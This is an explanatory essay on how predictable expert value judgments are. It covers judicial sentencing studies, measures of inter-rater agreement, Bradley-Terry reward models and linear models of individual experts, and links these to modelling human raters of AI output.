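# How predictable expert value judgments are, and what that means for models of human overseers

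## What it means to predict an expert's judgment

Experts decide questions that no fixed rule settles, such as how long a prison term should be, whether a patient needs an operation, or which research proposal deserves money. Experts who see the same case often decide it differently, and Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) call this variability "noise". Psychologists, legal scholars and computer scientists have built statistical models to predict what an expert will decide. AI developers now use models of this kind on a large scale, training their systems partly on predictions of how people would rate the output.

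In the spring of 1974, Partridge and Eldridge sent federal judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont identical files on a union official and asked them to sentence him on paper (*The Second Circuit Sentencing Study*, 1974). He was over forty, had three earlier convictions, and had been convicted at trial on nine counts of extortionate lending and related tax offences. Of the 45 usable sentences they received, one was three years in prison and another was twenty years and a $65,000 fine. The median was ten years and $50,000.

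The file is enough to predict prison, since all 45 sentences included it, and ten years would be a sensible guess at the length. But the judge who gave three years and the judge who gave twenty read the same file, so you would need to know something about the judges to predict that they would differ and which would be harsher.

The sentences in the exercise were hypothetical, so judges may have weighed them less carefully than real ones. Partridge and Eldridge thought this might exaggerate the spread, though not by much. When they kept only familiar types of offence and judges with more than five years on the bench, the disagreement looked much the same. The union official's case was not unusual, since the judges disagreed about whether to imprison the defendant in 16 of the 20 representative files.

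### Value judgments and forecasts

A rater is anyone who gives a judgment on a case, such as a judge, a doctor, a peer reviewer, or an annotator paid to compare chatbot answers. An overseer is a person whose judgments developers use to train, evaluate or correct an AI system.

Some of the judgments raters make are value judgments, meaning judgments of what is better or acceptable, and no later outcome can show that these are correct. Nothing that happened to the union official after sentencing could prove that ten years was right and three was wrong. Forecasts and diagnoses, by contrast, can be scored against an independent outcome, called a criterion. When a radiologist calls a shadow on a scan malignant, for example, a biopsy can later confirm or refute the call. We can use data to predict what a rater will say in both cases, but we can use it to check whether the rater is right only when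 a criterion exists, and a pure value judgment has none.

Most expert decisions combine a factual prediction with a value judgment. Judges estimate the risk of reoffending when they set bail, and doctors estimate a comatose patient's chance of recovery when they decide whether to continue life support. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) uses both as examples of decisions that rest on a prediction. But two doctors who both put the chance of recovery at 5 percent may still disagree about whether that is enough to justify continuing life support. Ratings of AI output also combine prediction and value judgment. When people say which of two statements is "better", their answer has a factual part and a value-laden part, as *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) points out, and a single choice records both without separating them.

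Sometimes the criterion exists in principle but nobody can observe it. When a judge detains a defendant, no one learns whether he would have turned up for court. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) notes that in such cases one can compare an automated prediction only with the human decision. A bail model can therefore appear to predict risk when, for every detained defendant in its data, it is predicting what judges decide.

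A model that perfectly predicts a rater's behaviour may still not capture what its user wanted. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) give the example of an algorithm meant to automate a radiologist's work. Its designers train it to predict the diagnosis the radiologist makes in the moment, but they hope to capture the judgment the radiologist would reach on reflection.

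### Three sources of prediction

The features of a case help predict an expert's judgment. In the 1974 experiment, every judge gave the union official at least three years, and none gave a defendant convicted of postal embezzlement more than one. A model given only the offence would rank those two sentences correctly for every judge in the circuit.

Rater characteristics are measured traits of the person judging, such as age, gender, ideology, specialty or career history. Partridge and Eldridge tested one of these, experience on the federal bench, and found that it explained very little. The sentences of longer-serving and newer judges differed significantly in one case out of twenty, which chance alone would produce. They also compared districts. Judges in the Eastern District of New York leaned towards severity, with 96 sentences above the circuit's median for the case and 57 below. But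 judges within each district disagreed far more than the districts differed from each other, and Partridge and Eldridge concluded that location mattered a good deal less than "the identity of the individual judge".

Knowing who gave each judgment (rater identity) lets a model learn from that person's past judgments without a theory of why they decide as they do. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, built a separate model for each of 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. After a hearing, these magistrates decide whether to recommend releasing a defendant on a personal bond or requiring a secured bond with a cash amount. In matched similar cases, the same magistrate reached the same outcome 76 percent of the time, compared with about 55 percent for two different magistrates.

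These sources overlap. If older judges are harsher, an older judge's record will already reflect that, so adding the judge's age to a model that has a long record may not improve its predictions. Traits are most useful for a rater who has no record yet. Some variation can't be predicted from any of the three, because the same person may decide the same case differently in the morning and in the afternoon. The share of disagreement that is stable, rather than passing like this, limits how well any model can predict judgments.

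### Why accuracy needs a baseline

Suppose an appeals court reverses the lower court in 65 percent of its cases. A rule that always predicts "reverse" is right 65 percent of the time without using any information about the case. A model that is right 70 percent of the time improves on that rule by five points, so it makes one-seventh fewer errors. At a court that reverses half the time, a model with the same accuracy would make two-fifths fewer errors than the rule.

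The right baseline also depends on which source of predictive accuracy is being tested. Suppose two judges, each sitting alone, split the invented court's cases equally, and one reverses 90 percent of the time and the other 40 percent. Always guessing reversal gives 65 percent accuracy. Guessing each judge's more common decision gives 90 percent for one and 60 percent for the other, or 75 percent overall. A model that is given the judge's name must therefore score above 75 percent to show that it has learned how the judges respond to the facts.

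The Texas magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5 percent of the 22,361 cases, so a rule that always predicts refusal would be right 82.5 percent of the time. The best simple decision trees (short chains of yes-or-no questions about the defendant) matched between 60 and 99 percent of the decisions, depending on the magistrate, but these scores mean little without knowing how often each magistrate refused. Manchanda and colleagues also report accuracies of 75 to 100 percent after excluding the cases that no good tree could predict, which necessarily raises the score. Those cases made up 2 to 33 percent of each magistrate's total.

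Manchanda and colleagues call the 55 percent agreement between magistrates close to random guessing, which is fair if the matched cases split evenly between grants and refusals. But two magistrates who each refused 82.5 percent of defendants at random would agree 71 percent of the time. The gap between 76 and 55 percent is better evidence than either number alone.

Prediction accuracy also has an upper limit, called the prediction ceiling. If a judge departs from her own usual decision one time in ten, for reasons nobody has recorded, no model can predict her with more than 90 percent accuracy.

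### Measures of agreement

Studies of raters report agreement using several measures, and values on one cannot be converted into values on another. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) describes the common measures and their assumptions.

Percent agreement is the share of cases to which two raters give the same label. It is easy to interpret, but it overstates how well raters agree when one label dominates, for the same reason that raw accuracy overstates how well a model predicts.

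Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement that chance would produce given how often each rater uses each label, and divides by the most that anyone could have gained over chance:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means systematic disagreement. Suppose two judges on the invented court each reverse 65 percent of the time and agree in 80 percent of cases. Chance agreement is 0.65² + 0.35², or about 0.55, and kappa is 0.56. Two magistrates who each refuse 82.5 percent of the time and have the same 80 percent agreement have a kappa of only 0.31. A known drawback of the correction is that kappa can be low even though the raters hardly ever disagree, when almost every case gets the same label.

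Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement chance would produce, and it handles any number of raters, missing ratings, and scales as well as categories. In a small example from Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, two observers sort ten items into two classes and agree on six. Alpha is 0.095, barely above zero, because one class accounts for 14 of the 20 labels and chance would do almost as well. (James describes alpha as equivalent to kappa for two raters with complete categorical data. On these ten items kappa comes to 0.091, so the two are close but not identical.)

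Alpha also depends on how much weight each disagreement gets. In a second example from Krippendorff, four observers rate twelve items from 1 to 5. Alpha is 0.74 if all mismatches count equally. It rises to 0.85 if mismatches are weighted by the square of the distance between the ratings, so that a 1 against a 4 counts nine times as much as a 1 against a 2.

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, suits numerical scores such as a reviewer's mark for a grant proposal. It is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from a named source, usually the case. An ICC of 0.30 for proposals means that 30 percent of the variation in marks reflects differences between proposals, and the rest comes from the reviewers and from error. Two choices change the number a great deal:

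- An ICC for consistency ignores a reviewer who always marks two points lower than a colleague; an ICC for absolute agreement counts that gap against them.
- An ICC can describe one rater or the average of several. If a single reviewer's ICC is 0.30, the standard formula gives 0.68 for the mean of five reviewers, with no reviewer any better than before.

The ICC also falls when the cases resemble one another. If a funder forwards only strong proposals, the same careful reviewers will have a lower ICC because the proposals differ less. James notes that the labels researchers attach to ranges of these scores, such as "moderate" or "substantial", are not universal. None of the measures shows that raters are right, since two doctors who share a mistaken belief can have a kappa of 1.

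### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Developers train a reward model on human judgments to score AI outputs. These judgments are usually pairwise comparisons, in which a rater reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Developers fit the model to many such choices so that it assigns each response a single number, its reward, and preferred responses tend to score higher. They then train a second model to produce responses that earn high rewards. At that stage the reward model stands in for the raters, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls it a "surrogate objective".

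The link between the scores and the choices is most often the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If r(x) and r(y) are the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, then

P(x preferred to y) = σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50 percent probability of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-reward response's probability to 73 percent, and a two-point lead raises it to 88 percent. For each comparison, training imposes a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the response the rater chose. The penalty is 0.13 if that probability was 88 percent and 2.13 if it was 12 percent. Training adjusts the rewards to reduce the average penalty. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026)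 describes this as logistic regression on differences in reward.

The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so adding 100 to the reward of every response changes no probability, and a reward of 7 has no meaning alone. Developers therefore test a reward model by how often it picks the rater's choice in pairs it has not seen. The baseline is 50 percent if the order of the two responses is random. The formula is a convenient way to turn comparisons into something a machine can optimise, and it does not require that human values really be a single number. The comparisons are judgments that people make under instructions and time pressure, and a rater may reward a confident answer that is wrong, a weakness that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes.

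In the formula, the reward depends on the prompt and the response, which together make up the case, but not on the rater's characteristics or past judgments. If 70 percent of comparisons favour x, the fitted gap in reward is 0.85, whether every rater wavers between x and y or seven in ten firmly prefer x and the rest firmly prefer y. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), pooling many people's choices in this way does not recover a neutral "human preference".

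## How disagreement between experts is divided into parts

To tell raters who firmly disagree from raters who are wavering, researchers write each judgment as a sum:

judgment = overall average + case + level + pattern + occasion

The case effect is the difference between the average judgment of this case and the average over all cases. The rater's level is the difference between that rater's average and the average over all raters, so a harsh judge has a positive level. Pattern is the rater's particular response to this case, after allowing for the case effect and the rater's level. It would recur if the rater saw the case again, unlike the occasion effect, which comes from mood, fatigue, the previous case and whatever else changes from day to day.

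Kahneman and colleagues call the variability in the last three parts "level noise", "stable pattern noise" and "occasion noise". More neutral names are level differences, pattern differences and occasion variation. If the parts are uncorrelated, their variances add up:

Var(judgment) = Var(case) + Var(level) + Var(pattern) + Var(occasion)

The first term ought to be large, because judges should treat a robbery differently from a petty theft. The other three together measure how much judgments of the same case differ.

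Suppose three judges sentence the same three offenders, and each judge would give the same sentences again tomorrow, so occasion variation is zero. The sentences are in years.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Judge's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 2 | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Judge B | 1 | 6 | 11 | 6 |
| Judge C | 3 | 8 | 10 | 7 |
| Case mean | 2 | 6 | 10 | 6 |

Judge A's level is −1, B's is 0 and C's is +1. The average of their squares gives a level variance of (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 2/3. If level were the only difference between judges, A would give one year less than the case mean every time, which is one year in case 1. A actually gave two, so A's pattern effect there is +1. The same subtraction in every cell gives the pattern effects:

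| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Judge B | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Judge C | 0 | +1 | −1 |

Six of the nine squares are 1 and the rest are 0, so the pattern variance is 6/9, also 2/3. The variance of the case means is 32/3, and the three terms add up to 12, the variance of all nine sentences.

If some trait, such as age, predicted each judge's average leniency perfectly, it would account for half of the disagreement (2/3 out of 4/3). No leniency score can explain the other half. For example, judge A is the most lenient overall and C is the harshest, but B gave the shortest sentence in case 1 and the longest in case 3.

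Which real judges are harsher also changes from case to case. In describing the 1974 experiment, the U.S. Sentencing Commission treats the few consistently harsh or lenient judges as less important than differences over types of crime. Some judges were relatively lenient with drug traffickers and harsher with white-collar offenders, and others did the reverse. BI Norwegian Business School (2026) describes research on the assumption that a stricter judge is stricter in every case. Judges often violated it, although those who chose the tougher outcome were still stricter on average than those who did not. A judge's average strictness can therefore be a real trait but a poor predictor of a single decision.

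### What each kind of study can measure

A study can separate level from pattern only if every rater judges the same cases, and it also needs the same raters to judge those cases more than once to separate pattern from occasion.

| Design | What it can measure |
|---|---|
| Many raters, one case, once | Total disagreement on that case |
| Each rater has different cases, assigned at random | Level differences |
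| All raters, the same cases, once | Case and level; pattern and occasion mixed together |
| All raters, the same cases, on several occasions | All four parts |

A Polish judicial exam is an unusually careful example of the one-case design. Uhl and Pickett (2025), in *Noise in judicial decision-making*, studied 232 candidates who each had six and a half hours to sentence the same defendant from a court file of over 100 pages. Their careers depended on the result, so inattention is unlikely to explain their differences. According to the Cambridge Institute of Criminology, 54 percent chose a suspended prison sentence, 30 percent community service, 9 percent immediate prison and 5 percent a fine. Two random candidates would choose different types of penalty about 60 percent of the time. But with only one case, nobody can tell whether a candidate who chose prison is harsh in general or reacted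 to something in this file.

Court records hold thousands of decisions by each judge, but no two judges decide the same case. If the court assigns cases at random, a judge with a longer average sentence is probably harsher, but otherwise that judge may have had worse offenders. Records can also show that a judge is relatively hard on one type of crime, but they don't directly measure how two judges would differ on the same case.

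Occasion variation is hard to measure because people remember their earlier judgments. A teacher who recognises an essay will tend to repeat her earlier grade, which makes her look more consistent than she is. This is less of a problem when cases are hard to recognise. Kahneman and colleagues cite a wine competition whose judges unknowingly tasted the same wines twice and gave only 18 percent of them the same score. They also cite a review of 41 studies in which professionals repeated their judgments, though none of the studies was designed to measure this kind of inconsistency. A single session can also distort estimates of a judge's level, since a judge in a bad mood may give longer sentences all afternoon and seem permanently severe.

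The general method for these analyses is generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed for educational and psychological tests. An analyst lists the sources of variation, estimates the variance from each, and calculates how dependable a score would be with more raters, cases or occasions. The method also corrects for having few cases. A judge's average over three cases still contains some pattern, because three deviations rarely cancel out, so level differences look larger than they are. If the three judges and three cases above were random samples, the corrected estimates would be 1/2 for level and 3/2 for pattern. A perfect leniency trait would then account for a quarter of the disagreement among judges in general, not half. Nine sentencing decisions are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the correction always lowers level's share of the disagreement.

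### The 1981 study of federal judges

The best-known example of the third design is a survey of US federal judges reported in *Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981). In the autumn of 1979, professional interviewers met 264 judges for about ninety minutes each, usually in the judges' chambers. The analysis of sentences covers 208 of them, who all sentenced the same sixteen hypothetical offenders.

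Half the offenders had robbed a bank and half had committed fraud. Each case card listed seven facts, including the offender's age, criminal record and role in the crime. The researchers used only extreme values, such as no arrests or twelve arrests with four convictions, and balanced them across the cards so they could estimate the effect of each fact separately. Judges could combine prison, supervised time and a fine as they liked, and the interviewers asked for the sentence the offender should actually serve.

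The average prison term was 84 months, or seven years. The split of the variance depended heavily on which part of the sentence the researchers analysed:

| | Case (%) | Judge's level (%) | Pattern and occasion (%) | Level as share of disagreement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to imprison | 37 | 10 | 53 | 16 |
| Prison time | 45 | 21 | 34 | 39 |
| Supervised time | 1 | 55 | 44 | 56 |
| Fine | 4 | 38 | 58 | 40 |

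For prison time, the case mattered more than the judge's general severity. For supervised time, the case hardly mattered, so a model given only the case card would have had almost no useful information for predicting it. The first row covers a yes-or-no decision, where a difference in severity affects only the borderline cases, so some of the 53 percent may reflect severity.

Going by Clancy and colleagues' figures, the 34 percent for prison time is all disagreement between judges. The variance of the sixteen case averages is about 15 (in squared years), which is already 45 percent of the total, so the case column includes every difference between the average sentences, whatever combination of facts produced it. Clancy and colleagues instead describe the 34 percent as a mixture of judges' responses to particular cases and interactions among the facts of a case, such as a guilty plea helping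 accomplices but not principals.

This affects the numbers most readers know, which come from *Noise*. Kahneman and colleagues give a standard deviation of 3.4 years between judges on the same case, 2.4 years for level alone, and an average gap of 3.8 years between two randomly chosen judges. A short summary by Kahneman and colleagues gives the gap as 3.5 years, and the original 1981 report contains no average gap. The book's figures are calculations that count only 23 percent of the variance as pattern, roughly the part that the 1981 report tied to single facts such as the offence. They therefore attribute 56 percent of the variance to the case, compared with 45 percent in the original table.

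With the original shares, the standard deviation is about 2.7 years for level, 3.4 for pattern and occasion combined, and 4.3 for all disagreement together. The average gap is then about 4.9 years, when the average sentence is seven years. Both estimates of the gap assume that sentences follow a normal distribution, which is only a rough approximation because sentences can't fall below zero.

The correction also changes the relative size of the parts. The book reports that level and pattern noise are about equal, but in the original table, pattern and occasion noise together contribute about 1.6 times as much variance as level noise. Slides from the National Academies rank pattern noise as the largest of the three types. The 1981 data fit that ranking but can't establish it, because no judge sentenced the same case twice, so pattern noise can't be separated from occasion noise.

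There is some evidence that the pattern was not just random variation. Sixteen cases allow fifteen independent comparisons, and random variation alone would spread the 34 points about evenly across them, at 2.3 points each. Judges' differing responses to robbery and fraud accounted for 11.7 points, and their differing responses to the offender's record accounted for 4.8.

Part of this could still be severity in another form. The calculation assumes that a harsh judge adds the same number of years to every sentence, but Kahneman and colleagues concede that harsh judges are more likely to lengthen sentences by a proportion. A judge who gives 50% more than average would add six months to a one-year sentence and seven and a half years to a fifteen-year one. The additive split counts that difference as pattern, although a model could capture it with one number per judge. If severity were exactly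 proportional, it would account for about a fifth of the 34 points, so most of the pattern would remain.

Clancy and colleagues also used the judges' attitudes, ideology, background and region to explain about 40 percent of the variance in their average prison terms. The useful predictors were mostly views about what punishment is for and whether the system achieves it, along with political ideology and being in the South. Career history added little. But the averages reflect only the level differences, which were 39 percent of the disagreement over prison time, so these predictors account for roughly 15 percent of the total. The figure for new judges would probably be lower, because the researchers selected the predictors from a longer list using the same 116 judges.

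### The prediction ceiling

Occasion variation sets the limit on any model of an individual rater. Write a judgment as y = s + e, where s is the stable part (case, level and pattern) and e is the occasion effect. The reliability of a single judgment is the stable share of its variance:

reliability = Var(s) / Var(y)

Let m be a model's prediction. The model has no information about e, so m can vary together with y only through s, and the covariance of m with y equals its covariance with s. Dividing by the standard deviations gives

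corr(m, y) = corr(m, s) × √reliability

A correlation can't exceed 1, so a model's correlation with a single judgment can be at most the square root of that judgment's reliability. Researchers can estimate reliability by having raters judge the same cases twice and correlating the two sets of answers. If those answers correlate at 0.64, the model's correlation with a single judgment can be at most 0.80.

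A model can therefore agree with a judge more closely than she agrees with herself, because her second judgment has its own occasion effect and a good model's prediction has none. Dividing the model's correlation with her judgments by the square root of their reliability gives its correlation with her stable view. Statisticians call this the correction for attenuation. For example, a model that correlates at 0.60 with judgments of reliability 0.64 correlates at 0.60/0.80, or 0.75, with the judge's stable view.

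A model with less information has a lower maximum score. In the 1981 data, a model given only the case could reach at most √0.45, or 0.67, on prison time. Adding each judge's average severity would raise the maximum to 0.81. A model that had also learned each judge's patterns could go higher, but estimating how much higher would require repeated judgments. A score of 0.65 would therefore be close to the maximum for the first model but mediocre for the last.

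Like an ICC, these ceilings fall when the cases resemble one another. Raters who remember their first answers bias the estimated ceiling upward, and raters who sincerely changed their minds between sessions bias it downward. The ceiling also rises if the model has information about the occasion, such as the time of day, because part of e then becomes predictable.

### What averaging removes

If several raters judge a case independently, their individual differences partly cancel. With k raters drawn at random from a large pool, the variance of the average around the pool's mean for that case is

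(Var(level) + Var(pattern) + Var(occasion)) / k

Averaging the judgments of k judges divides the standard deviation of their disagreement by the square root of k. For the 1981 judges, it would fall from 4.3 years for one judge to 1.9 years for the average of five. Differences between cases would then account for about 80 percent of the variance in prison terms, compared with 45 percent for a single judge. The same arithmetic applies to any panel that grades the same items, such as physicians grading AI answers.

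Asking one rater five times is much less useful. It reduces that rater's occasion variation but leaves level and pattern unchanged, so a harsh judge's average is still harsh. The formula also fails if raters influence each other, so Kahneman and colleagues recommend collecting judgments before any discussion.

Averaging over more raters does not remove a tendency they all share. If every judge in the pool gives longer sentences to black defendants than to white defendants for the same crime, the average does so too. This is a bias by the standard that race should not affect a sentence, but the variance equation counts it as agreement because it is part of the case effect. Averaging can also remove things worth keeping. If one judge gives three years and another gives twenty, the average is eleven and a half, which may serve neither judge's purpose.

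### The dispute over the word "noise"

One objection to calling disagreement between judges "noise" is that the word assumes one answer is right and the rest are errors, when the judges may hold different and defensible views about punishment. The term comes from measurement, where a bathroom scale is noisy if it shows different weights for the same person in quick succession. The person has a true weight, but a criminal sentence has no comparable true value. A 2021 post on the legal blog Simple Justice, *the sound of uniqueness*, makes the milder complaint that the word is vague and easy to confuse with other things, though it accepts that the underlying point is valuable.

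The 1981 survey gives the objection some support. Interviewers asked each judge for the main goal of their sentence in four of the sixteen cases. More than half of those asked named the same goal in only four cases. Judges who wanted to keep the offender off the streets tended to give longer terms than those who hoped to rehabilitate him. They named the goal after setting the sentence, so some may have been rationalising. But the final report of the wider project, *Federal Sentencing* (1981), also found judges divided over goals, especially over rehabilitation and just deserts. Some of the variance classed as level and pattern in the equation is therefore disagreement about values.

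Kahneman and colleagues accept much of this. They treat the average sentence for each case as if it were the just one, and admit that this assumption is wrong. They write that a deviation from the average "may in fact correct an injustice", and accept that some variation is useful when it reflects changing values and starts a debate that changes the law. Kahneman told Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, that measuring noise does not require knowing the correct answer. That much is true, because the variance equation has no term for the correct answer.

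They call the variation a fault because identical cases should be treated alike. Someone who doesn't know whether three years or twenty was right for the union official in the 1974 experiment can still object that his sentence depended on which judge got the file. Sunstein (2025) makes this objection in *Noisy Law*, defining noise in law as "unjustified variability" whose results are likely to be unpredictable and unfair.

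This is a good argument against the lottery, but it supports less than the word "noise" suggests. If every judge had given the union official twenty years, the sentences would have been consistent but might still have been far too long. The argument also applies only to cases that really are alike. An experiment can ensure this by giving every judge the same case, but in court someone has to decide which differences between cases matter. TRAC's *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges* points out that differences between judges are not the same as unwarranted disparity, because judges need discretion to weigh the whole case.

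The argument applies only where an institution's members are supposed to reach the same judgment. Kahneman told Nesterak that nobody wants all film reviewers to be identical, and that a team with varied expertise should produce varied judgments. Whether level and pattern differences are faults therefore depends on the raters' purpose. Occasion variation is much harder to defend. A judge may have good reasons for being harsher on fraud than her colleagues, but she would not cite her mood that morning to justify a decision.

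## Statistical models of a single expert

A formula returns the same answer for the same case, unaffected by mood or fatigue. Psychologists have therefore tried fitting a formula to one expert's judgments and using it in the expert's place. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) traces the idea to 1923, when Henry Wallace, later a US vice-president, proposed analysing corn graders' judgments.

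The usual method is called policy capturing. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, describes the steps:

1. Describe every case by the same list of numbers, such as test scores. Psychologists call these numbers cues.
2. Ask one expert to judge many cases from the cues alone.
3. Run a linear regression with the expert's judgments as the outcome. It finds the weight for each cue that brings the weighted sum as close as possible to the judgments.
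4. Apply the weights to new cases to predict what the expert would say.

The set of weights is the expert's "policy". Suppose the regression for an invented judge gives

sentence in years = 2 + 0.75 × earlier convictions + 3 if the robber was armed

The formula predicts 8 years for an armed robber with four earlier convictions. If the judge gives him 10, the extra two years may reflect her mood that day or something in the file that the formula leaves out. No step requires knowing the right sentence.

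A regression formula will partly fit even random ratings. With 11 cues and 33 cases, such ratings would typically correlate at about 0.6 with the formula fitted to them. Analysts therefore need to test the formula on cases they did not use to fit it. Using the formula in place of the expert is called judgmental bootstrapping, which is unrelated to the resampling method called bootstrapping.

### The lens model equation

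Whether the formula is more accurate than the expert depends on how each of them relates to the criterion. The lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed, treats the judgment and the criterion as two separate functions of the same cues. An analyst runs one regression to predict the expert's judgments and another to predict the criterion. The expert's accuracy is then

r_a = G R_e R_s + C √(1 − R_e²) √(1 − R_s²)

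- r_a is the correlation between the expert's judgments and the criterion.
- R_e is the correlation between the criterion and the formula fitted to it, so it measures how well a weighted sum of the cues can predict the outcome.
- R_s is the correlation between the expert's judgments and the formula fitted to them.
- G is the correlation between the predictions of the two formulas. It is 1 if the expert weights the cues in the right proportions.
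- C is the correlation between the errors of the two formulas. It is positive if the expert makes good use of something both formulas miss, such as a cue that matters only in combination with another.

Replacing the expert with the formula sets R_s to 1 and removes the second term, so the formula's accuracy is G R_e. The formula gains accuracy by following the policy perfectly but loses whatever the expert knew that a weighted sum can't express, so it is an improvement only if the gain exceeds the loss.

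Goldberg's averages for a group of clinical psychologists show the size of each effect. G was 0.68, R_e was 0.46, R_s was 0.77 and C was 0.08. The first term is 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.77, or 0.241, and the second is 0.08 × 0.888 × 0.638, or 0.045. Their sum is an accuracy of about 0.29. The actual average was 0.28, because putting averages into the equation is not quite the same as averaging the results. The formula's accuracy is 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.313. Perfect consistency therefore adds 0.072 and the lost knowledge subtracts 0.045, for a net gain of about 0.03.

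Researchers often call R_s "consistency", but it also depends on whether the expert's rule is linear. If a clinician calls a patient psychotic only when two scores are both high, a weighted sum of the scores would fit her judgments imperfectly even if she applies that rule identically every time.

### Goldberg's 29 clinicians

The averages come from a study of 861 psychiatric patients whose hospitals had diagnosed them as psychotic or neurotic. Each patient had taken the MMPI, a personality questionnaire that yields a profile of 11 scores. The psychologist Paul Meehl had asked 29 clinical psychologists to rate every profile on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. He chose this task because clinicians believed the scores had to be read together as a pattern, which a weighted sum should capture poorly.

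Goldberg fitted a formula to each clinician's ratings and compared both with the hospital diagnosis. Of the 29 formulas, 25 were more accurate than the clinician they modeled. (Dawes gives the number as 26, but Goldberg's table shows 25.) Both were poor at the task, with an average correlation with the diagnosis of 0.31 for the formulas and 0.28 for the clinicians. The differences were small, with a formula's correlation at most 0.07 higher than its clinician's and at most 0.01 lower.

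The result held on new cases. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to half the profiles and tested them on the other half, they again won 86 percent of the comparisons. When he fitted them to only a tenth of the profiles, they won 72 percent.

Two further results support the explanation that the formula is more accurate than the clinician because it removes inconsistency. First, Goldberg averaged the ratings of all 29 clinicians, which cancels most of their individual variation, and the average correlated at 0.35 with the diagnosis. A formula fitted to this average correlated at only 0.33, because there was little inconsistency left to remove. Second, in one of the seven groups of patients, the typical clinician's correlation was 0.20 and the typical formula's was 0.13. C was 0.19 in that group, the highest of the seven, and about half of the clinicians' accuracy came from the second term of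 the equation, which the formula discards.

This study measured accuracy against diagnoses by clinicians at the hospitals. The clinicians used more information than the test profile, but their diagnoses were still judgments and could have been wrong, so "more accurate" here means closer to a better-informed diagnosis.

### How large the advantage is across studies

Karelaia and Hogarth's *Determinants of linear judgment* (2007) averaged the terms of the equation over 259 tasks from 78 papers. About four-fifths were laboratory tasks, and many let people practise. The journal version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 tasks from 86 papers. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, included only studies without feedback or practice, which they considered closer to everyday work. They also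 estimated what the values would be without measurement error.

| | Karelaia and Hogarth | Kaufmann and colleagues, uncorrected | Kaufmann and colleagues, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's accuracy (r_a) | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Match between formulas (G) | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Predictability of criterion (R_e) | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Fit to the person (R_s) | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Formula's accuracy (G R_e) | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.62 |

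The formula's advantage is 0.09 in the first column and 0.07 in the second. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) also reports an average advantage of 0.07 in a slightly larger set of studies, with the formula ahead in 42 of 52 tasks.

Kaufmann and Wittmann put the formula's corrected advantage at 0.23, but they subtracted people's uncorrected accuracy (0.39) from the formula's corrected accuracy (0.62). Correcting both gives an advantage of 0.17. That figure still depends on an assumed reliability of 0.90 for judges in several fields where Kaufmann and colleagues had no reliability data. The uncorrected advantage of 0.07 is a safer guide to what someone would gain by using such a formula.

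The gain may be even smaller for experts. Kaufmann and Wittmann's uncorrected average is 0.03 for experts, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.10, and 0.12 for novices. But their corrected figure is higher for experts (0.22) than for novices (0.17), so the effect of expertise remains unclear. Karelaia and Hogarth also found that the model had a smaller advantage over experienced judges, and over people who had to work out the cue values themselves. C was larger in both situations, which suggests that people were using information the researchers had left out of the formula.

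Whether a formula predicts better than the expert it models can also depend on how the analyst prepares the cues. Dawes describes a study by Libby in which 43 bank loan officers used five financial ratios to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74 percent of the time and the formulas modelling their judgments 72 percent, and 77 percent of the officers beat their own formula. Goldberg later reanalysed the same judgments after rescaling the ratios, some of which had very lopsided distributions, and found that 72 percent of the formulas beat their officers.

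### Random weights

In 1971 Dawes said these formulas succeed because they extract the valid principles an expert follows and discard the lapses. He withdrew this explanation a year later in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, writing "I was wrong" (Dawes, 1972). He had begun to wonder whether the expert's weights mattered at all.

To find out, he had an assistant build formulas with random weights. They first put the cues on a common scale and set the direction of each one, so that a higher test score, for example, always counted in a student's favour. A computer then drew the size of each weight at random, 10,000 times for each data set. The table shows the average correlations with the criterion that Dawes reported in 1979.

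| Task | Person | Formula fitted to person | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Graduate grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values of ellipses in a laboratory task | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

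In three of the five tasks, random weights did better on average than weights fitted to the person. Equal weights did better than both in all five. The fourth row is the weakest evidence against human judgment, because the admissions committee's 0.19 comes from only 23 students.

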